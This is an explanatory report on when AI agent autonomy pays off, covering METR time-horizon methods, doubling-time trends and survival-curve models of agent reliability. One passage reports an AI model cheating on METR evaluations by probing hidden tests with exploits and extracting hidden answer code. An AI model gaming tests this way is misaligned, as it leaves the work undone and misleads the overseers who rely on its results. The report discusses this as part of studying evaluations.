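# Task Length and the Value of AI Autonomy: When Human Approval and Single AI Calls Cost Little, and When They Cost a Lot

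## The claim about long tasks and the designs it compares

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, take actions as well as write text. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or looking up a record, reads the result, and repeats this until it stops. Programmers are the main users so far. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the roughly one million agent actions sampled, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

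Anyone who deploys an AI agent has to decide how much it may do alone. A person can approve each action before it happens, or the builder can use the model only to answer set questions, so that it doesn't choose any actions. Both restraints have drawbacks, which are commonly thought to be small on short tasks and large on long ones. If so, an office whose work comes in half-hour jobs could keep people in charge at almost no loss. But this view has to be made more precise before anyone can test it, because "long" has at least three meanings here and people call very different systems "agents".

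### One refund, four designs

A customer writes to a shop to say her lamp arrived broken and ask for a refund. The shop could use AI to handle her request in four ways.

- Single call. A clerk pastes the email and the refund policy into a model and asks for a reply. The model drafts one. The clerk looks up the order, issues the refund and sends the letter herself.
- Fixed pipeline. A programmer has written code that runs the same way for every email. The code asks the model what kind of message this is, fetches the order, asks the model whether the policy covers the case, pays out if the amount is under a limit, and has the model write the letter. If the customer wants a new bulb instead of money, the code has no branch for that and the email goes to the clerk.
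- Gated agent. The model gets the email and some tools (order lookup, refunds, mail) and works out its own order of steps, a step being one action. Before each step it waits while the clerk clicks yes or no. Some gated agents wait only at set points, for instance before money moves.
- Unattended agent. This is the same model with the same tools and nobody clicking. The clerk sees a closed ticket.

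In both bounded designs, the single call and the fixed pipeline, the AI does not choose the course of the work. The line between them and the two agents is roughly the one that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang drew in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), where "workflows" follow code paths that a programmer fixed beforehand and "agents" direct their own process. The distinction is less clear in real systems. One of the workflows in that post has a central model that splits the job into subtasks and hands them out, so the AI chooses part of the course. People use the word "agent" even more loosely in everyday speech, and Willison, in a blog note about the post, also titled *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use the word assume everyone shares their definition.

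*Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) separates carrying out a given plan from forming the plan. A pipeline mostly carries out a plan. A gated agent forms its own, as an unattended agent does, and differs only in needing permission to act. A single setting can therefore switch between the two. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve every action by default, but users turn this off more often as they get used to it. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%.

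Permission is also different from ability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) uses "autonomy" for the most complex class of tasks that an agent can finish end to end with acceptable reliability. In this report, the word means how much people let the agent do, so an agent that is able to do a job may still have to ask first.

### What the autonomy premium counts

The autonomy premium is how much more an unattended agent achieves, after costs, than a gated agent or a bounded design built on the same model and given the same tasks.

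The condition "on the same model" matters because the code and instructions around a model (its scaffold) can change results enormously. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) reports that one model produced only plans under a weak scaffold but valid data policies under a strong one. Comparing this year's agent with last year's chatbot would mix up the effects of the model, the scaffold and the autonomy. The comparison also needs a well-built alternative to the agent, because beating a careless pipeline shows very little.

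Three quantities go into the count. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that succeed, $m$ the minutes of human attention per attempt (approving, checking, cleaning up) and $d$ the hours until the result is ready. Let $v$ be what a success is worth, $w$ the cost of a human minute and $c$ the cost of an hour's delay. With $U$ for the unattended agent and $X$ for the design it competes with, the premium is

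$$P = v\,(p_U - p_X) + w\,(m_X - m_U) + c\,(d_X - d_U).$$

This treats a failed attempt as worth nothing. If a failure does damage, such as sending a refund to the wrong account, that damage must also be subtracted.

Most of the premium over a gated agent should come from the human minutes and delay that autonomy saves, because the two systems would take much the same steps. The success term could even be negative, since the clerk may catch a mistake. The success term is probably the largest part of the premium over a bounded design, because the pipeline fails whenever the job departs from its planned steps. These are different premiums, so an estimate of one can't be used for the other.

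Either could be zero or negative. Anthropic warns in its post on building agents that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of the source code of 13 coding agents, cites earlier work in which a fixed pipeline (find the faulty code, repair it, rank the candidate repairs) matched or beat agents on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from software projects. Letting the AI choose its own steps gave no advantage there, but the result comes from one benchmark and dates from 2025, so it may well not hold for current models.

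### Two claims that can fail separately

The view about long tasks contains two claims:

- (a) The premium is small on short tasks.
- (b) The premium grows with task length.

Claim (a) fails if, on tasks that take a skilled person about half an hour, an unattended agent beats a good bounded design or a gated agent on the same model by a margin the user would pay for. The tester has to state beforehand what margin counts as small, because otherwise any result could be made to fit the claim. Several kinds of short task could be counterexamples. For instance, a person might take ten minutes to find out why a checkout page shows an error, but the contents of each log file determine which one to open next, and a single call cannot open any.

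The premium on short tasks can be small even if AI does those tasks badly. When the best systems could complete roughly hour-long test tasks half the time, Epoch AI, a research institute, asked why billions of people still write their own emails, most of which take less than an hour. If all four designs write poor emails because none of them has the sender's knowledge, the premium is zero and (a) is true, but none of the designs helps people with their email.

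Claim (b) fails if the premium stays level or shrinks as tasks get longer, over a range where the unattended agent still succeeds reasonably often. Outside that range the comparison is uninformative, because two designs that always fail are equally good. Claim (b) can also hold against one design and fail against another, for instance if a gated agent needs many more approvals on longer tasks while a good pipeline keeps pace with the unattended agent.

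Neither claim implies the other. The premium could be tiny at both half an hour and eight hours, or it could be large at half an hour and larger at eight. A comparison at one task length cannot test (b).

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest source is Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which was online by 2017. It responds to a safety proposal that Gwern traces to Holden Karnofsky, which is to build AI as a tool that works out the options and displays them, as Google Maps does, and leave the acting to people. Gwern gives two reasons why this approach will not last.

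One is speed. By Amdahl's law, if a person accounts for a share $s$ of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole at most $1/s$ times faster. The person therefore becomes more of a bottleneck as the AI improves. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where if a human overseer causes half of the delay in each decision, the system can become at most twice as fast.

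The other reason is performance, and Gwern's argument here is an early version of both halves of the claim. He argues that an agent can always choose not to act, which turns it into a tool, so it does as well as the tool where actions are unhelpful and better where they help. He adds that the gap "probably grows" as tasks get more difficult and valuable.

The speed argument applies directly to the clerk and the lamp. It is also a problem for claim (a), because a trade is about as short as a task can be, yet it is where a human in the loop costs the most ($c$ is enormous in the formula). The performance argument applies less well. Gwern says the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon to make exploring worthwhile. Even then, the argument shows only that the best possible agent is no worse than the best possible tool. An actual model may take a harmful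 action that a pipeline would have ruled out, and the pipeline has the programmer's knowledge of the job built into it. Much of the essay's evidence also concerns how neural networks choose their training data or direct their computation, which is very different from whether a person approves each step.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, takes the opposite view. He describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", and concludes that there is no compelling practical reason to build general agents that modify themselves. Writing about AI research, he distinguishes participation, where people act inside the process and may delay it, from guidance, where they set objectives and assess results, and monitoring, where they watch so that they can intervene. The distinction bears on the cost of human involvement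 because guidance and monitoring need not slow the research.

Drexler's argument about time seems at first to conflict with (b). He argues that fast tactical choices, such as missile guidance and trading, favour direct AI control, while in long-range strategy quality matters more than speed, so people can take the AI's suggestions and keep the decision. On that account, restraint sacrifices least where the horizon is longest. I think the conflict is smaller than it looks, to the extent that a strategy involves a few large decisions, which a person can keep with little loss, while an eight-hour programming job involves hundreds of small ones. Drexler was also writing in 2019 about systems that did not yet exist, and he offers no measurements.

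The Anthropic post is the closest thing to current practical advice. Schluntz and Zhang recommend the simplest design that works. They write that a single call with good examples and retrieved documents is usually enough for many applications, that pipelines suit well-defined tasks, and that agents are for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or write down a fixed path. They base this on work with dozens of customer teams and report no controlled comparison.

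Their test is predictability, and Gwern's was difficulty. Task length is a natural but imperfect proxy for both. A plan for eight hours of work has more places to go wrong than a plan for half an hour. But translating 400 product descriptions would take a person days, and a pipeline can do it. Fixing the broken checkout page is a ten-minute job that calls for an agent.

### Why safety researchers care about the answer

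A bounded design can take only the actions its builders coded, and a gated agent can act only with human approval. People who worry about AI systems acting on their own would like such designs to stay common. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says the labs are trying to make AIs agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Gwern also expected a shift to agents, and called reliance on tools an unstable equilibrium because people who use agents will outcompete people who don't.

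That pressure is as large as the premium. If (a) and (b) both hold, restraint sacrifices little on short tasks, while the pressure to drop it falls on long tasks and grows as models become able to do longer ones. If (a) is true and (b) is false, restraint sacrifices little on tasks of any length, and the instability argument loses most of its force. If (a) is false, even a company that only handles refunds loses something through restraint.

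People's behavior is already somewhat consistent with the claim. In Anthropic's usage data, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more from experienced users, who grant more freedom anyway. Either way, the data measure how much autonomy people allow, and they could be allowing it without gaining much.

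### Three clocks and a running example

Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. Run time is the clock time the AI spends on it. The number of steps is how many actions the AI takes. For the broken lamp, the task length might be six minutes, the run time forty seconds and the number of steps four (made-up figures).

People often mistake a time horizon for a run time. A time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50%. METR (2026), the research organisation that made the measure popular, stresses that it is the amount of human labour an AI can replace at that rate, and that AIs usually finish much faster than people. Task length also depends on who sets the times. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, those people know less about the task than someone who does it as their job, so the times are probably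 too long for an expert.

Anthropic's study shows how much run time and task length can differ. The median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026. METR had estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the same period, at nearly five hours. Anthropic cautions against comparing the two directly, since one is run time and the other is task length. Run time also falls when a model gets faster or when several copies share the work, even if the task stays the same.

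Task length, number of steps and run time each affect a different term of the premium. Success is usually measured against task length. The number of steps determines how often a gated agent must ask for approval, and therefore how many human minutes it uses. Run time, plus the time the agent waits for answers, determines the delay. Gating can therefore cost more for a short task with many steps than for a long task with few.

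From here on, this report uses one example, and all its numbers are invented. The example has two tasks, with task lengths of 30 minutes and 8 hours. In it, an unattended agent has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours, and a bounded design on the same model has a 50% time horizon of 1 hour.

The horizons alone do not strongly support (b), even with a fourfold lead. If success falls steadily as tasks get longer, both designs succeed more than half the time at 30 minutes, which is within both horizons, and less than half the time at 8 hours, which is beyond both. The gap in success is therefore under 50 percentage points at each length, and the length at which it is wider depends on the shapes of the two curves.

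The premium also depends on how much a success is worth. If that value is proportional to the labour the success replaces, a 10-point lead in success rate is worth 3 minutes of skilled work on the short task and 48 minutes on the long one. The premium would then grow sixteenfold even though the gap in success rates stayed the same. A fair test of (b) therefore has to report that gap, or the premium per hour of task length, alongside the total premium.

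## Measuring task length and an agent's time horizon

The two horizons in the running example don't determine how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and testing the claim about long tasks requires that whole curve. The usual way to estimate such a curve is METR's method. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which METR still follows, though it has since changed the tasks and corrected the statistics. The agents work unattended in every run, so a METR horizon is evidence about only one side of the autonomy premium.

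### From a pile of tasks to a curve

METR starts by collecting tasks, and its 2025 suite had 170 from three sources. HCAST, a collection of mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, supplied 97, which take people from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research-engineering problems of eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues wrote the other 66, which take one to 30 seconds, so they could also measure models from before 2023. One of these short tasks is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies about thirty times faster.

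METR doesn't count a job as long if several people could easily divide it among themselves. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the 400 product descriptions from the earlier example would be a short task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried.

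METR next times professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, as they attempt the tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. The 2025 paper draws on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts (the $n$th root of the product of their $n$ completion times), which limits the effect of one very slow person. Researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no usable human time, including 21 in the original suite.

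Leaving out the failures matters because only 286 of 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. If half of the people who try a task fail, its official length is based only on how long the other half took.

Then the agents try the same tasks. METR puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small development set, and runs the agent several times on each task in a separate test set, with limits on time and text. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task, and METR now launches six. A program scores each run, and METR turns the score into a pass or a fail. For HCAST, the pass mark is the score the human was trying to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Software and human reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated.

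The last step is a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to passes and fails. If $t$ is the task length, the probability of success is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, $\beta$, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the bracket by the same amount as going from four to eight. METR picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It also weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, a group of similar tasks, so that twenty near-copies do not dominate the fit.

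### One fit by hand

Suppose testers run the unattended agent from the running example eight times on each of four tasks. All the numbers are invented, and each task is the only one in its family, so the tasks have equal weight. The column $x$ gives the number of doublings from four hours.

| Task length | $x$ | Passes in 8 runs | Curve with $\beta = 0.6$ | Curve with $\beta = 0.77$ | Curve with $\beta = 1$ |
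|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | −3 | 7 | 78% | 83% | 89% |
| 2 hours | −1 | 4 | 60% | 63% | 67% |
| 8 hours | +1 | 4 | 40% | 37% | 33% |
| 32 hours | +3 | 1 | 22% | 17% | 11% |

Setting the derivatives of the log-likelihood to zero gives two conditions for the best curve. The first is that the curve's predicted passes must add up to the observed total of 16. The results are symmetrical around four hours, so any curve with $h$ at four hours meets this condition, whatever its steepness.

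The second condition is that the totals must still agree after multiplying each count by its $x$. The observed sum is $-3\times7 - 1\times4 + 1\times4 + 3\times1 = -18$. A curve with $\beta = 0.6$ is too shallow and gives −14.9, while one with $\beta = 1$ is too steep and gives −21.3. The fit is $\beta = 0.77$, which gives −18.0. The agent has a 50% horizon of four hours, and the curve predicts 83% success on 30-minute tasks and 37% on 8-hour tasks.

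The agent actually passed the 8-hour task in half of its runs. The curve doesn't show this because it describes a typical task of that length, not a particular one. In METR's real data, success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean the agent has a 50% chance on each task of that length. Someone with one recurring kind of job will learn more from ten trial runs on it than from the horizon.

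If we remove the 32-hour task and fit the curve again, the same agent's horizon rises to about five hours, because no result on a very long task is left to pull the curve down. The same problem affects METR's measurements for the strongest models.

### The readings so far

METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It has 228 tasks, and those of eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models on it. Seven of them show how much a change of tasks can move the numbers:

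| Model | 50% horizon on the old suite (minutes) | On Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Confidence interval on 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

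METR (2026) explained in a March post that these figures are slightly wrong because its fitting program had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, most of the tasks are shorter than its horizon, and a shallower curve through them reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the table's values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high. The confidence intervals are much wider than the correction.

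With the corrected program, Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite.

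The June reading for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is harder still to interpret. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same simple scaffold. In some runs it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's hidden tests were. In another task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

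- Cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule: 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40.
- Cheating runs are thrown out: 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400.
- Cheating counts as success: more than 270 hours.

METR does not consider any of these robust. The first comes closest to what someone handing over real work would care about, since a run that passes the scoring by cheating leaves the job undone. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats.

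METR published its next large update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present results for public models, and the rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks far longer than any in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a figure from The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about one work week. The figure is second-hand and has no interval, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

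### Three doubling times

People quote very different speeds for the growth of the horizon, and most of the difference comes from which years they include.

The seven-month doubling time is based on the longest record. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, for the leading models from 2019 to early 2025. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, and the fitted trend doubles every 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. The January update gives 196 days. METR did not rerun the oldest models for the update, so the updated trend combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for all later models.

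Fitting the trend from 2023 onward gives a doubling time of about four months, or 131 days on the new suite (interval 107 to 161). The old suite gave 165 days for the same period. METR attributes the difference to the new suite's lower estimates for the two GPT-4 versions and higher estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which make the trend line steeper. Newsroom America says METR's original plot showed a doubling time of four months, but the original paper says seven. Faisal's article puts the current doubling time at 3.6 months.

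The 89-day doubling time is fitted to models released since 2024, and the old suite gave 109 days for the same period. METR's comparison gives no confidence interval for either figure. The trend line has few points, because only eleven of the models on the new suite were state of the art at release, and Kwa and colleagues had already said they had low confidence in a trend from 2024 alone. The two GPT-4 versions date from 2023, so they don't affect this trend. The change of tasks probably still explains part of the faster growth, because the new suite gives higher estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which are near the end of the line. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones and measure a slightly different trend.

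In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of a little under 4 at the slowest of these rates, 7 at the middle one and 17 at the fastest. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the slowest rate is too low. In January, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but she raised her own median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after the release of Opus 4.5, which had reached about five, and in March she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. Opus 4.6 is only one model, and its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours is too wide to settle the rate. Later readings also point to a doubling time shorter than seven months, but they come from a different suite or from the range where the old suite works worst.

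### Where the numbers are weakest

The old suite has too few long tasks. Its roughly 230 tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. The horizon estimate depends heavily on which tasks are common at a given length. The March post calls this the biggest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in both directions. In that post, METR found that Opus 4.6's horizon drops from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes if it counts only the tasks it has kept private. Almost all of the difference comes from the public RE-Bench tasks, where Opus 4.6 did extremely well. It succeeded every time on one task that Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR attributes the drop to the large effect a handful of tasks can have.

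Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 have measured human times. The March post compared tasks that had several timings, or both a timing and an estimate, and concluded that 80% of single human attempts take between about a third of the true length and three times it. For researchers' estimates, the range is a quarter to four times. These errors make the longest tasks in the suite look longer than they are, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up in that group. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

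The shape of the curve can also mislead. A logistic curve predicts that a strong model almost never fails a very short task, but real models occasionally do. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Across the other kinds of curve that METR tried, Opus 4.6's horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5.

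*How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, argues that once METR assumes a logistic shape, a new model needs to solve only one more task to continue the trend, and that METR adds models only when it expects them to push the frontier. It also points out that some bands of length hold few tasks, many of them cybersecurity contests, so Claude models' low scores between two and four hours might reflect a reluctance at Anthropic to train on cybersecurity. This last point is strong, because a company's training choices in one field can move a number that people read as general ability. The argument about shape is weaker. Several of METR's alternative curves assume no logistic form, and a factor of 1.5 is small beside the roughly two hundredfold growth from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. On the choice of models, METR says that it has limited capacity and that nobody should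 treat its list as a complete record.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Most critics worry more about what the tasks leave out than about the statistics. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people share the chart with the implication that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR's tasks are self-contained, they have clear instructions, and a program can mark them, which is true of few jobs. METR accepts this and says that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do any 8 hours of a professional's working day.

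Kwa and colleagues scored their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. The trend over time was similar for both. This similarity is METR's best answer to its critics, but it supports only the estimated growth rate of the time horizon, not its level, and a program could score every task in the comparison. In a later study, METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when reviewers judge the whole result and not only whether it passes automatic tests.

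Who is timed makes an even larger difference. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors and the staff who maintain METR's own software on a small set of code changes from that software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. METR's curve correctly predicted the agents' results from the contractors' times but overestimated them from the maintainers' times.

This matters when applying a METR horizon in an office, because whether a task is "short" depends on who is doing it. Suppose the task in the running example takes 30 minutes for an employee who knows the system. If the same ratio held, a newcomer would need between two and a half and nine hours, and it would count as a long task on METR's curve.

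According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of the company's own research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. Applying METR's formula to the October rates, with the slope of 0.77 from the invented example, gives a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours. A work week is about sixteen times as long, but the two figures might be compatible if OpenAI based its times on researchers who know its code, because a factor of sixteen is within the range that Kwa and colleagues found between maintainers' and contractors' times. The agents' success also varied widely with the kind of work. They completed 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code for the systems that run finished models.

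Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He puts the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, and says that estimates on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long. Those estimates were extrapolated from a general index of model ability, not measured by METR. Some of the gap must also come from the difference between newcomers and experts. Naam cites an estimate that this difference is up to tenfold, and argues that it is too small to explain the gap.

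He also argues that progress on real work is much slower than on the benchmark, but OpenAI's figures support this less clearly. With the same formula and slope, the rise from March to October implies that the horizon grew to four to five times its length in seven months, doubling every three to three and a half months. With a steeper slope of 1, it doubled about every four months. Naam finds much slower growth from June to October at 80% success. Both results could be right if most of the gain came before June, or if agents improved more on hard tasks than in reliability on easy ones.

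METR's November update partly addresses the critics' objections by including tasks that a program can't grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the change and said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

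## Finding the task length at which an agent needs no review

An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours fails half of its four-hour tasks, so someone has to review everything it hands in. To stop reviewing, an office needs to know the task length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time, or as often as the office requires. METR's headline figure is the 50% horizon because it is the easiest to estimate reliably. Estimating a stricter horizon from it requires an assumption about how success falls as tasks get longer. Two assumptions that fit METR's data about equally well can give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of twenty.

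### A constant chance of failure

The simplest assumption is that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of a task, however far it has already got. Minutes here measure the length of the task, not the agent's run time. Ord (2025) assumes this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrowing the idea from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate.

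To turn this into a curve, cut a task of length $t$ into $n$ equal pieces and give the agent a chance $\lambda t/n$ of failing in each. It succeeds only if it gets through all of them, so as the pieces get smaller the probability of success becomes

$$S(t) = \left(1 - \frac{\lambda t}{n}\right)^n \to e^{-\lambda t}.$$

At the 50% horizon, $T_{50}$, this equals one half, which makes $\lambda = \ln 2 / T_{50}$ and $S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. Setting $S$ equal to any success rate $p$ gives the horizon for that rate:

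$$T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

The 80% horizon is about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon. As a check, an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three stretches in a row has a 51% chance of completing all three. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth.

Ord uses the model to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't complete two days' work just by working for two days in a row. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has a 25% chance of getting both days right. The model would hold exactly if every long task consisted of many small ones, the agent had to succeed at each one, and it could never repair an earlier mistake.

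Ord drew the curve over the results that Kwa and colleagues had published for six agents and judged by eye that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable parameter and METR's has two. He wrote that someone should run a formal comparison.

Ord calculates that, if the model is right and horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after. If horizons double every four months, the lags shrink to about half a year and two years.

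### A hazard rate that falls

Ord had already noticed that people don't follow his curve. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. With a constant hazard rate, about 6% of their attempts at 12-hour tasks would have succeeded, but more than 20% did. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability, which produces the same pattern.

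In February 2026 he gave up the constant rate for AI agents too. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits the change to a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who used the Weibull distribution, the next simplest curve in survival analysis. It adds one number, the shape $k$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}, \qquad T_p = T_{50}\left(\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}.$$

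With $k = 1$, this reduces to the constant-hazard model. With $k$ below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every AI model. His estimates for leading models run from about 0.6 to 0.9, and Ord describes most agents as close to 0.6. The estimate for people is 0.37.

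Ord changed his mind because the shape parameter was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains.

The shape of the curve has hardly changed as models have improved. Instead, the hazard rate has fallen by the same factor at every point of the task. The web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* includes a proof that this lengthens the horizons for all success rates by that same factor, whatever the shape of the curve. This agrees with the doubling times Kwa and colleagues found, which were 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon.

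In the running example, a constant hazard rate gives the unattended agent a 16% chance of a fatal error in each hour. With a shape of 0.6, it has a 26% chance in the first hour and, if it gets through the first seven hours, an 8% chance in the eighth. The table also includes METR's log-logistic curve, with the slope of 0.77 from the invented test results in the last section.

| Invented agent, 50% horizon of 4 hours | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 0.77 |
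|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the 30-minute task | 92% | 82% | 83% |
| Success on the 8-hour task | 25% | 35% | 37% |
| 80% horizon | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 37 seconds |

For a given horizon, a falling hazard rate means a higher success rate on long tasks and a lower one on short tasks. A person with the agent's four-hour horizon and a shape of 0.37 would succeed on 73% of the 30-minute tasks, which is below the agent's rate, and on 41% of the 8-hour tasks, which is above it.

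### What METR's data leave open

The Weibull and log-logistic columns are almost the same except in the last row. Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fits METR's results slightly better, but Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he thought it more plausible before seeing the fits. For the real models, the Weibull's 99% horizon is about a twentieth of the log-logistic's. The size of the gap depends on the slopes. It is only threefold in the table, but with a log-logistic slope of 1, the log-logistic 99% horizon would be 2.4 minutes, twelve times the Weibull's. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain" and that much useful work needs that level of reliability.

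More testing could settle the matter in principle, but it would take far more tasks than METR has. On five-minute tasks, the Weibull curve in the table predicts 93.4% success and the log-logistic curve predicts 95.2%. By a standard sample-size calculation (5% significance, 80% power), telling these apart would take about 1,500 independent tasks, and METR's whole suite has 228, of all lengths. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of defects. If one short task in a hundred has a broken test that rejects correct work, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%.

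The term "hazard rate" also implies more than the data show. METR records how long a task takes people and whether the agent passed at the end, but not when a failed run went wrong. The curves compare agents' results on one-hour tasks with their results on different, eight-hour tasks, so they don't measure how often an agent that gets through the first seven hours of a task fails in the eighth.

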